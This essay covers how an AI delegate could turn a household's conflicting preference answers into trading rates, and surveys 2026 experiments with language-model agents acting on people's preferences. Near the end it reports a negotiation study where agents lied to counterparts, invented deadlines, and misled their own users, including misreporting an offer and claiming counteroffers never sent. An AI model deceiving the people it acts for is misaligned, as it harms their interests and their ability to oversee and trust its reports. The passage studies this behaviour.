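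## Ways to draw a usable rate from conflicting answers

Suppose a household values its wetland at four archives in one survey and at two in another. Its AI delegate still has to respond if someone offers three archives for the wetland. The delegate could correct the answers for known biases, act only when both answers support the same decision, or help the household reach a more considered view. Some economists think it should ignore survey numbers altogether.

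### Correcting the answers

Health economists have gone furthest with correction, because two of their standard methods for valuing a health condition disagree. Both use a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). In the time trade-off, people say how many healthy years would be as good as a longer period with the condition. In the standard gamble, they imagine a treatment that either cures or kills them, and say what chance of a cure would leave them indifferent between the treatment and living with the condition. Under expected utility theory, in which people weight each outcome by its probability, someone who answers 75% gives the condition a value of 0.75.

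Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed a way to correct such answers. They use prospect theory to describe how people answer and expected utility theory to decide on their behalf. Suppose people compare the treatment with living with the condition, which has value U. A cure is then a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U. If p is the chance of a cure that makes someone indifferent,

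w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Here λ is the extra weight people give to losses, while w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights they give to the probabilities of gains and losses. Solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

For someone who answers 75%, takes probabilities at face value and counts losses double, U is 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. On this account, the person asked for such a high chance of a cure partly because of loss aversion, and the correction removes that effect.

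Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion and probability weights separately for each of 97 students in Rotterdam, along with how much they valued extra years of life. They then corrected the students' answers to both methods. These are the average values for the mildest of three conditions, with the exchange rates they imply:

| | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
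|---|---|---|
| Value of life with the condition, uncorrected | 0.665 | 0.750 |
| Value of life with the condition, corrected | 0.492 | 0.506 |
| Years of cure worth one year of healthy life, uncorrected | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Years of cure worth one year of healthy life, corrected | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Curing the condition for a year adds 1 − U, which gives the exchange rates. Before the correction, the two methods gave rates of three and four, and a delegate would have had to choose between them. Afterwards both gave about two, and the methods no longer differed significantly for any of the three conditions. Bleichrodt and colleagues had earlier removed a similar discrepancy between two ways of valuing gambles.

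Still, two methods can agree on a wrong number. The corrected values are far below 0.876, the official Dutch value for the same condition, although the students' uncorrected answers were already low. The agreement also depended on measuring each student's probability weights in detail. When Lipman and colleagues fitted a standard curve instead, the two methods still differed by about 0.1. The formula holds only if people take life with the condition as their starting point, but some participants in earlier studies seem to have started from full health.

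### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Correcting for bias has a more basic problem if people have no unbiased preferences to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who correct choices in this way picture a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has shown that this inner person exists or explained how they would form preferences.

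They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They then suppose he has unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is nearer the front. Removing every flaw in his reasoning would therefore not reveal a hidden preference for cake or fruit.

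The coffee mug experiment raises the same difficulty, since it doesn't show whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' too low. Suppose a household would want at least 7.2 archives in exchange for its wetland. A delegate that assumed losses count 1.8 times as much as gains would divide by 1.8, get four, and accept an offer of five. The household would have refused that offer, and the delegate could call the refusal a mistake only by assuming that loss aversion is a bias and not part of what the household cares about.

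Defenders of correction have tried to justify it without assuming an inner person. *The econ within or the econ above* bases the idea on structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on a flawless reasoning process. This avoids the odd psychology but may not help a delegate, since a household can usually make two conflicting answers fit together by giving up either one.

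Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest correction, which they call regularisation. A professional who needs consistent numbers may adjust a client's answers to fit a model, as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the client really wanted. This suits the case Bleichrodt and colleagues had in mind, in which a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues called their own assumptions controversial but the best available for "quick and dirty data". If the patient is awake, they prefer an interview in which the patient reconsiders the conflicting answers. A delegate that can reach its principals could also ask them to reconsider.

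### Acting only where the answers agree

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to avoid guessing at hidden preferences. As Infante and colleagues describe it, they separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to what is best. The position of the cake on the counter is one example. The planner treats one option as better than another only if the person chooses it under all these conditions.

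This gives a delegate a range instead of a single rate. Suppose acceptable ways of asking yield values of 1.8, 4 and 13 archives for the household's wetland. The lowest rate would apply if the household overstates the wetland's value more than the archive's, and the highest if it is as reluctant to part with things as people are in an average study of buying and selling prices. A delegate selling the wetland can safely accept more than 13 archives and refuse fewer than 1.8. Between those limits, the answers conflict and the delegate has no instruction.

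This rule is attractive for an agent that could do harm by overstepping, because the agent makes no trade that any of the questionnaires would rule out. It also protects the household from a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. But Infante and colleagues point out that an agent that never trades has the same protection, and the rule can come close to never trading. If offers were spread evenly between one and 15 archives, 80% of them would fall inside the range. Accepting more methods can only widen that range. And where people choose the wetland but put a higher price on the archive, the rule does not rank even one wetland against one archive.

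Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices made when people could not properly take in the information or carry out their intentions, and then instructing the planner "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". A delegate could easily justify discarding the prices given by people who saw only one set of dinnerware and had nothing to compare it with. In the disease problem, however, nobody has shown that people understood "200 will be saved" any better or worse than "400 will die".

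The range also depends on what the planner counts as irrelevant. If owning the wetland only changes how the choice is described, the delegate should keep both the buying and selling rates in its range. If ownership gives the household a real reason to want more, only the selling rate matters for a sale, and the range may be much narrower. Sugden has suggested treating citizens as principals and public decision-makers as their agents. People who know that their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices. On that view, a delegate selling a wetland should use the rate the household would give as a seller.

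### Helping people to construct a view

If people form their values while they answer, as Slovic holds, researchers could help them do it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed in 1993 that survey designers should work more like architects building a defensible value than archaeologists uncovering one. They wanted people to break a complicated good into parts, judge each part and combine the judgments.

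The household might first say that its wetland is worth four archives. Asked about the parts, it might value the birds at two archives, the walks at three and the flood protection at one, for a total of six. It would then have to decide whether it had forgotten something the first time or counted something twice the second time. It could give reasons for the rate it settled on, which few people could do for the first number that came to mind.

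The statistician Leonard Savage once resolved a conflict between two of his own choices by revising one of them. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, he preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences conflicted with his own theory of rational choice. He rewrote the options as prizes on 100 lottery tickets and saw that, in each decision, 89 tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 mattered. He decided that he would not give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, so he changed his second preference to match the first and felt that he had corrected an error.

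Infante and colleagues reply that Savage only added a third question and used it to overrule the second answer. Someone who reflected in a different order might have kept the second answer and changed the first. The constructed rate may therefore depend on the process that produced it, and a facilitator who chooses the parts and their order has much influence over it.

In deliberative valuation workshops, small groups hear evidence, ask questions and discuss a programme before they value it, sometimes with several days to think it over. Their valuations can change a lot as a result. Douglas MacMillan and colleagues reported in 2002 that workshop participants would pay less to conserve wild geese in Scotland than people who answered an ordinary interview. In 2006, Begoña Álvarez-Farizo and Nick Hanley found that participants' values for improving a Spanish river changed when they moved from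 answering individually to thinking as a group. Some of that change may come from answering a different question, about what the community should do instead of what suits one's own household.

The evidence on consistency is mixed, and more of it comes from studies of practice than of discussion. In 2008, Ian Bateman and colleagues had people value a series of similar goods and found that the first price they saw influenced them less as they gained experience. But in the noise experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the effect of the first price persisted through nine paid rounds. Even if workshops produce more coherent rates, those rates describe the few dozen people who attended. A delegate acting for a whole town would have to assume that everyone else would have changed their minds in the same way.

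### Some number or no number

The economist Jerry Hausman thinks that the problems with survey values cannot be fixed. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, summarises his 2012 case. He pointed to the gap between buying and selling prices, hypothetical bias, and insensitivity to the size of the good, all of which had persisted despite two decades of improvements in method. He concluded that respondents "invent their answers on the fly" and that having no number is better than having one from contingent valuation. He would leave such values to experts, who could advise on public decisions.

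This matters especially for a delegate, because a precise but baseless number can do more damage than an admitted gap. A delegate with no rate would have to ask before trading a wetland for archives, but one told that a wetland is worth four archives will accept five without hesitation.

Catherine Kling, Daniel Phaneuf and Jinhua Zhao took the other side in the same journal issue, in a paper on whether some number had become better than no number. They compared surveys with the information decision-makers would otherwise have, and saw a place for carefully designed ones. Richard Carson argued in the same issue that leaving passive-use value out of an analysis in practice sets it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Hanley and Czajkowski believe researchers now know enough about good practice to produce useful estimates, though they don't defend every survey either. Regulators have often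 acted on this view. Between 1982 and 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency included estimates of non-use values in 13 of its 16 regulatory assessments on water quality.

Some of the anomalies Hausman lists also occur in real markets, as the OECD notes. This is a better reply to him than pointing out how often the numbers are used, which doesn't make them right. The gap between people's buying and selling prices is one such anomaly, so it isn't a reason to distrust surveys in particular. This reply works less well for insensitivity to size, because shoppers rarely pay the same for one item as for a hundred.

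Experts can also replace only part of what a survey measures. An ecologist knows far better than a household how many birds a wetland supports and how much flooding it prevents, but she doesn't know how much the household cares about birds. If she supplies a rate, it will reflect her own values or her guess at the household's. Public decisions have more legitimacy than an expert's guess, but a council vote on one wetland gives a delegate little guidance about the next trade.

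### People who are unsure of their own rate

All of these approaches treat the household as having one answer at a time. In 1994 Richard Dubourg, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes allowed for people not knowing exactly what a good is worth to them. In a study of road safety, they looked for the most each person was sure they would pay and the least they were sure they would not, and used the interval between the two to measure how imprecise that person's preferences were. They did the same for compensation. Many of the intervals were wide, though not wide enough to account for the whole gap between buying and selling prices.

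A delegate could ask for an exchange rate in the same way. The household might be sure that it would refuse three archives for its wetland and sure that it would accept seven, but be unable to decide in between. This range reflects the household's doubt about its own answer, whereas the range from Bernheim and Rangel's rule may come from confident answers that differ from one question to the next. A household that really values five archives about as much as its wetland would lose little, by its own judgment, whichever way the delegate decided. But a household that is sure of four on Monday and sure of 13 on Tuesday could lose a great deal.

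### An offer of five archives

Suppose the delegate is told that one wetland equals four archives, and somebody offers five archives for the household's wetland. If the household values each archive equally, its gain, measured in archives, is five minus the true rate. A delegate with a fixed-rate mandate accepts the offer, while one given a range from 1.8 to 13 refers it back to the household.

| True rate | Fixed-rate mandate | Refers back, household decides by its true rate | Refers back, offer expires first |
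|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | +3.2 | +3.2 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 13 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rate does well unless the true rate is 13, in which case it loses more than it could gain in the other two cases together. Let p be the probability that the rate is 13, and suppose the other two rates are equally likely. The average gains are then

fixed rate: 2.1 × (1 − p) − 8p

referring back: 2.1 × (1 − p) − c

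where c is the cost of bothering the household, also measured in archives. Referring back is better whenever 8p is more than c. Even if there is only a 5% chance that the rate is 13, it is worth asking as long as the household would give up to 0.4 archives to be consulted. The fixed rate loses on average once p is above about 21%.

Delay can reverse this. If asking costs nothing but half of all offers expire before the household replies, referring back earns only half as much, and the fixed rate is better as long as p is below about 12%. That condition is hard to meet here because the household already owns the wetland, which makes a rate based on what it would want as a seller a realistic possibility.

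### Asking only what could change the decision

The household would soon lose patience if the delegate referred everything back, so the delegate needs to choose its questions well. It may also have no sensible way to put a probability on 13. Minimax-regret elicitation, which Craig Boutilier and other computer scientists developed for software that makes decisions for people, addresses both problems. The regret of a decision is how much worse it turns out than the best alternative. For each decision, the software calculates the largest regret consistent with what the person has said so far, then provisionally picks the decision with the smallest such value.

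Accepting five archives could leave the household worse off by as much as 13 − 5 = 8, while refusing could leave it worse off by at most 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. The delegate should therefore refuse if it cannot ask. For a single offer, the rule is to accept only if the offer is above the middle of the range, which is 7.4 here. If the top of the range were 7.2 instead of 13, the middle would be 4.5 and the delegate should accept.

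If the software can ask questions, it looks for one whose answer would reduce the largest regret, and stops when the remaining regret is small enough to tolerate. Asking "Would you take three archives?" might not help, because a no would leave any rate from three to 13 possible. Either answer to "Would you take five?" would settle whether to accept the offer. Now suppose the buyer adds a footpath, which the household values at between half an archive and one archive. The offer is then worth between 5.5 and 6 archives, still below the middle of the range, so no answer about the footpath could change the provisional refusal. The delegate should therefore ask about the wetland instead.

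The method needs fewer questions because it treats each answer as final, which is risky when answers depend on the wording. A household asked "Would you sell your wetland for five archives?" is prompted to think as a seller and may well say no. "Which would you rather have, the wetland or five archives?" resembles the choosers' question in the mug experiments and may get the opposite answer. After either answer, the software would permanently rule out every rate that contradicts it. A delegate could ask both questions and go ahead only if the answers agree, but this would interrupt the household one more time.

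## Experiments with AI agents that act on people's stated preferences

A delegate that asks the household two questions about every offer saves it little effort. In 2026 several teams of researchers tested whether an AI agent could instead learn a person's trade-offs from a few choices or a written description, and then act on them. The tests used purchases, lotteries and small bargaining games, where the researchers could compare the agent's choices with the person's own or with values they had assigned. None of the agents described here traded a public or moral good on anyone's behalf, and none acted on a group's mandate. The results apply only to the language models named, several of which already have successors.

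### Written instructions against past choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, first posted March 2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent what you want, using decisions by 267 American adults. Each person first made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. With those choices still in view, they then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

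For each person, the researchers set up two agents with Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's first 13 choices and the other their written instructions. The researchers counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly. The bonus came from a randomly drawn decision, made either by the person or by one of the agents, so people had a reason to write useful instructions.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
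|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The agent given a person's past choices predicted more decisions correctly than the agent given instructions. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a decision in 13. Both results are less impressive given that an agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65% of the time. The agent with past choices got 99% of the easy questions right, where one lottery was much better than the other, and about 70% of the rest. None of the new questions exactly repeated an old one, so we don't know how often people would have made the same choice twice, or how much more accurate an agent could have been.

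Two of a person's choices between harder lotteries were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the written instructions. So few were enough because one number, a person's dislike of risk, explains much of how they choose between lotteries. A standard economic model with little more than that number predicted 75% of the new choices. An agent acting for a household that cares about wetlands, archives and clinics would have to learn several exchange rates, and it could learn little about them from two choices.

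Ellis and Huang argue that people's instructions were weak because instructions are hard to write. People wrote 239 characters on average, while Claude wrote 1,546 from the same choices, and its instructions did about as well as the choices themselves. Written instructions can therefore convey people's preferences, even if most people struggle to write them. A delegate could draft instructions from a household's choices and ask the household to correct them, though Ellis and Huang did not test whether people would agree that such a draft described their preferences. The quality of the draft also depends on the model that writes it. When the researchers repeated the study with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's own.

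Past choices worked better for 46% of people and written instructions for 28%, with a tie for the other 27%. Some of this split must be chance, because one decision in 13 could move a person from one group to another.

Using written instructions instead of past choices reduced accuracy most for people whose choices violated expected utility theory, as Savage's first answers to Allais did. The researchers could observe up to four such inconsistencies per person. Each one lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 points for past choices.

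People were also poor judges of which agent would serve them better. When they had to entrust their decisions to one of the two, only 56% picked the more accurate agent (excluding ties), which is not statistically different from chance. They mostly picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were wrong. Those who trusted their own instructions expected them to do better than their past choices, but on average the instructions did worse. A household's confidence in the mandate it has written is therefore weak evidence that the mandate will work.

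When written instructions conflicted with past choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. If the household's mandate asks for four archives per wetland but its past choices imply seven, whether its delegate accepts an offer of five might depend on which company's model it runs on.

Ellis and Huang call the instructions stated preferences and the choices revealed ones. A discrete-choice experiment falls in between, since it collects choices that are usually hypothetical. Ellis and Huang's result supports giving a delegate the household's answers to such a survey as well as a summary of them. But it is not evidence that hypothetical choices about wetlands are as informative as lottery choices for real money.

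### Shoppers who don't yet know what they want

In *Beyond expert users* (June 2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin looked at shoppers who cannot answer a question about a product because they have never thought about it. Most people can name a price limit straight away, but they may need to see some sweaters before they know which neckline they like, and they may need an explanation before they can choose between viscose and lyocell.

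The researchers first asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. People could then state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation.

The main test, CoShop, uses simulated shoppers built from records of what real people had bought or rated highly. Each shopper starts out aware of only a few of the features it wants in a piece of clothing, a film or a book. It becomes aware of others only if the agent asks, shows or explains in a suitable way. After at most five exchanges, the agent recommends five items and the shopper picks one. The agent succeeds if that is the item the real person had chosen.

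Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time when simple questions could bring out every preference, and 27.7% of the time when some needed examples or explanations. The researchers also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b. The best result for any model was GPT-5.2's 56% for clothes, and the best result for books was 20%.

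The models found products well enough. They asked plenty of questions but hardly ever explained a technical feature, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm something they had already made clear. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's product descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A delegate could fail in the same way if it asks people how many archives a wetland's flood protection is worth without explaining how much flooding the wetland prevents.

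The simulation fits the view that people discover their preferences, although Saracay and colleagues describe their shoppers as constructing them. Every simulated shopper has a correct item from the start, and its preferences never change once it becomes aware of them. If people instead construct their values as they answer, there is no correct item, and the agent's choice of examples helps determine what they end up wanting. Steering people this way would be a serious fault in a delegate, and CoShop cannot detect it.

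### A model's guess as a starting point

A delegate could start from a guess about what similar households usually want, before the household has answered any questions. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, posted October 2026) tested guesses by Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model. Each guess is a trade-off in ordinary units, such as how much a commuter would pay to save an hour. Software converts that amount into a coefficient for a logit model, then updates it with Bayes' rule as the person makes choices.

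The researchers tried this on seven sets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards. These are four of the results before the software had seen any of a person's choices:

| Choices predicted correctly | No information | Qwen's guess | Model fitted to other respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in London | 22% | 62% | 78% |
| Beer, American buyers | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| Cars, American buyers | 34% | 52% | 64% |
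| Cars, Chinese buyers | 36% | 44% | 50% |

The 40-point gain for London trips looks slightly better than it is, since picking at random would have been right 25% of the time. The guesses are still useful when a delegate has no other data, but a small survey can match them. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, they did as well as a survey of about 6 to 40 people. Counting only correct predictions, they matched a survey of at most about six people on every data set except beer. A delegate that already has answers from a few dozen neighbours would therefore gain little from a guess.

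The model's stated ranges were also far too narrow. In tests on Swiss travellers, the researchers had to widen them about 16-fold before the software learned from people's choices at a good speed. If a model put the household's value for the wetland between $35 and $45, widening that range 16-fold would stretch it from −$40 to $120, leaving it unclear whether the household likes wetlands. A delegate that relied on the narrow range would stop asking questions too early, because no answer would seem able to change its decision.

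### Gaps in the mandate

No mandate covers everything another party might offer. Suppose the household asks for four archives per wetland, and somebody offers three archives and a visitor centre. The mandate does not mention visitor centres, so the delegate's language model has to supply a value. If the model's choices treat the centre as worth two archives, the delegate accepts. But if the household would value the centre at half an archive, it loses the equivalent of half an archive, even though the delegate followed every instruction.

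*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) measured the trade-offs that models supply in such cases. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 240 choices between hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. The researchers fitted a logit model to the choices and compared the implied willingness to pay (WTP) with results from a 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel.

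| WTP in Hong Kong dollars per night | Hotel guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Value of the view divided by value of a refundable booking | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

All three models gave the view less weight than the guests did, and gave the club and a refundable booking more, so they also traded these features off at different rates. The guests valued the view about six times as much as a refundable booking, but each model would choose the refundable booking over the view.

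Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only for comparison, not as correct values. Guests at one hotel may differ from other travellers, and GPT-4o's value for the view was not statistically different from zero. Still, a delegate should act on its principal's trade-offs, and these three models would value the same room differently.

A few words in the prompt changed the values a great deal. Llama's valuation of access to the club fell from $1,874 to $864 without the clause about breakfast and evening cocktails in the club's description. Someone bargaining with a delegate might therefore get more for something just by describing it at length.

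A short description of the user had even larger effects. When the prompt described a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheaper room every time. When it described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's implied value for the club rose to 92,562 dollars a night, although rooms in the hotel cost at most 3,200. Such a high figure makes some sense, because price hardly matters to someone whose employer pays. The value of the view relative to the club changed much less, from 0.31 to 0.18.

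### Simulated respondents

If models' answers matched people's closely enough, researchers could simulate a survey instead of running one. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, September 2026) simulated six published choice experiments on political questions, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama models. Each simulated respondent had the demographic profile of a real one and faced the same choices. Of these tests, this one comes closest to public goods because its topics included climate agreements, immigration and housing, but the models only answered a survey and did not bargain for anyone.

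The models often reproduced how popular each feature was, and sometimes whether it made people more or less likely to choose an option. They did badly on the size of the effects, which an exchange rate depends on, and on differences between groups and individuals' choices. Hung and colleagues add that the published results may have been in the models' training data, and that the models are probably worse at simulating people than the figures suggest.

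*Beyond Averages* (2026) largely avoids that problem by using an unpublished experiment from 2010 on purchases of Korean instant noodles. Language models matched the differences between promotions reasonably well, but not the variation between people, especially in how many packets each person bought. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) likewise found that models reproduced the direction of several effects in a well-known survey experiment, but the sizes of those effects depended on the model.

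Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on relevant examples, can improve its estimates of willingness to pay (WTP). *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT's WTP estimates were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign until researchers fine-tuned it on people's conjoint answers about the same kind of product. Collecting those answers requires a survey much like the one the model was supposed to replace.

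Simulated respondents may also be too consistent. Reusens and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than people did, and others in which language models chose more consistently between gambles. A simulated survey could therefore miss the preference reversals that real households show and make an exchange rate look more dependable than it is.

### Bargaining for a person

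In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people play a game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate that made the move itself. Players could ignore the help on any turn and play on their own.

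| | Would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| No AI | 21% | (baseline) |

The last column gives the gains as a share of the most that a group could have earned. In an earlier study, groups without AI reached about 54%. The delegate did best, although people mostly preferred the adviser. The evidence for the delegate's advantage is only suggestive, with a p-value of 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help.

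Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", in which players weakened or ignored the adviser's good suggestions. Their data only partly fit this explanation. Trades that began with an AI-assisted offer were about equally common with the adviser and the delegate, and created nearly the same joint gain (3.20 and 3.29, respectively). The gain differed more for trades that began with an offer players made by hand, at 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The researchers think the delegates' offers improved trading for everyone. But players decided when to use the delegate, so the turns they kept for themselves may have been easier. The model also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider the adviser's suggestions.

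The researchers assigned the value of every chip, so nobody had to work out or describe a preference. At best, the experiment shows that a delegate bargains well when it has the right exchange rates. Even with those rates, only one player in five wanted to use the delegate again.

Players might accept a delegate more readily if they could stay involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how that involvement affects the agent in 11,200 negotiations across seven games, with eight models from the GPT-5.6, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In some runs the agent received a fixed description of its user's preferences. In others it could consult the user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, and needed the user's consent to a deal.

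Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain disappeared when the user sent only messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user gave real answers only at the start. The average gain was not significant in two games where the parties divided several kinds of items, such as food, water and firewood. Those games are the closest to trading wetlands for archives, because success depends on finding out what each side values more, and holding firm on a single price helps little.

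Having a user also led to more misconduct. In dealing with the other side, agents with a user made false claims, invented deadlines or offered terms outside the game about twice as often as agents without one. They also misled or pressured their own user in 14.3% of games. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and others claimed to have sent counteroffers they never sent. Another language model judged the agents' conduct. The misconduct was not associated with higher earnings.

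Referring a doubtful offer back to the household protects the household only if the delegate reports the offer correctly. If the delegate says five archives are on offer when there are only three, the household could agree to a trade it would otherwise have refused. It is safer to show the household the other side's actual offer along with the delegate's summary.

### What the other side can work out

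A delegate bargains badly if the other side knows the least its principal would accept. A buyer who learns that the household would give up its wetland for anything above four archives has no reason to offer 12. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, April 2026) tested how much a shopping agent reveals about the most its user would pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 played a buyer of headphones, a seller, and a third agent that read the conversation and estimated the buyer's limit.

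In half of the 720 conversations, the buyer agent had a budget and an instruction to keep it secret. In the other half, it had only a description of a person, such as a graduate student with very little money or a consultant who flies a lot. The researchers had matched each description with a willingness to pay (WTP) between $50 and $500. For every extra $100 of WTP, the estimate rose by $100 when the agent had a description and by only $21 when it had a secret budget.

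Removing the personal details from the transcripts barely helped. The estimate still rose by $93, because the agent's behaviour also gave clues about the buyer. For example, an agent for a poor student questions whether a $40 upgrade makes sense, and an agent for an audiophile asks about sound quality. Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling the agent to be discreet cannot solve the problem, since it discloses no secret and only shops as its user would.

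The researchers assigned a WTP to each description instead of measuring any real person's. The same model also played every part, so it may have been unusually good at recognising its own portrayal of a student. Individual estimates were off by $48 on average, but a seller needs only a rough estimate to quote the consultant a higher price than the student.

The household therefore has to choose how much to tell its delegate. Bare numbers reveal less, but they leave more gaps for the model to fill with its own trade-offs. A description of the household might help fill those gaps, but it would weaken the household's bargaining position. Arcanjo and colleagues give some reason to prefer the numbers, since personal details made little difference to the value of Qwen's guesses on most of their data sets. For American car buyers, the guesses were right 56.5% of the time without such details and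 52.3% with them. If that also holds for wetlands and archives, the household would do better to list more rates and limits and leave out personal details.
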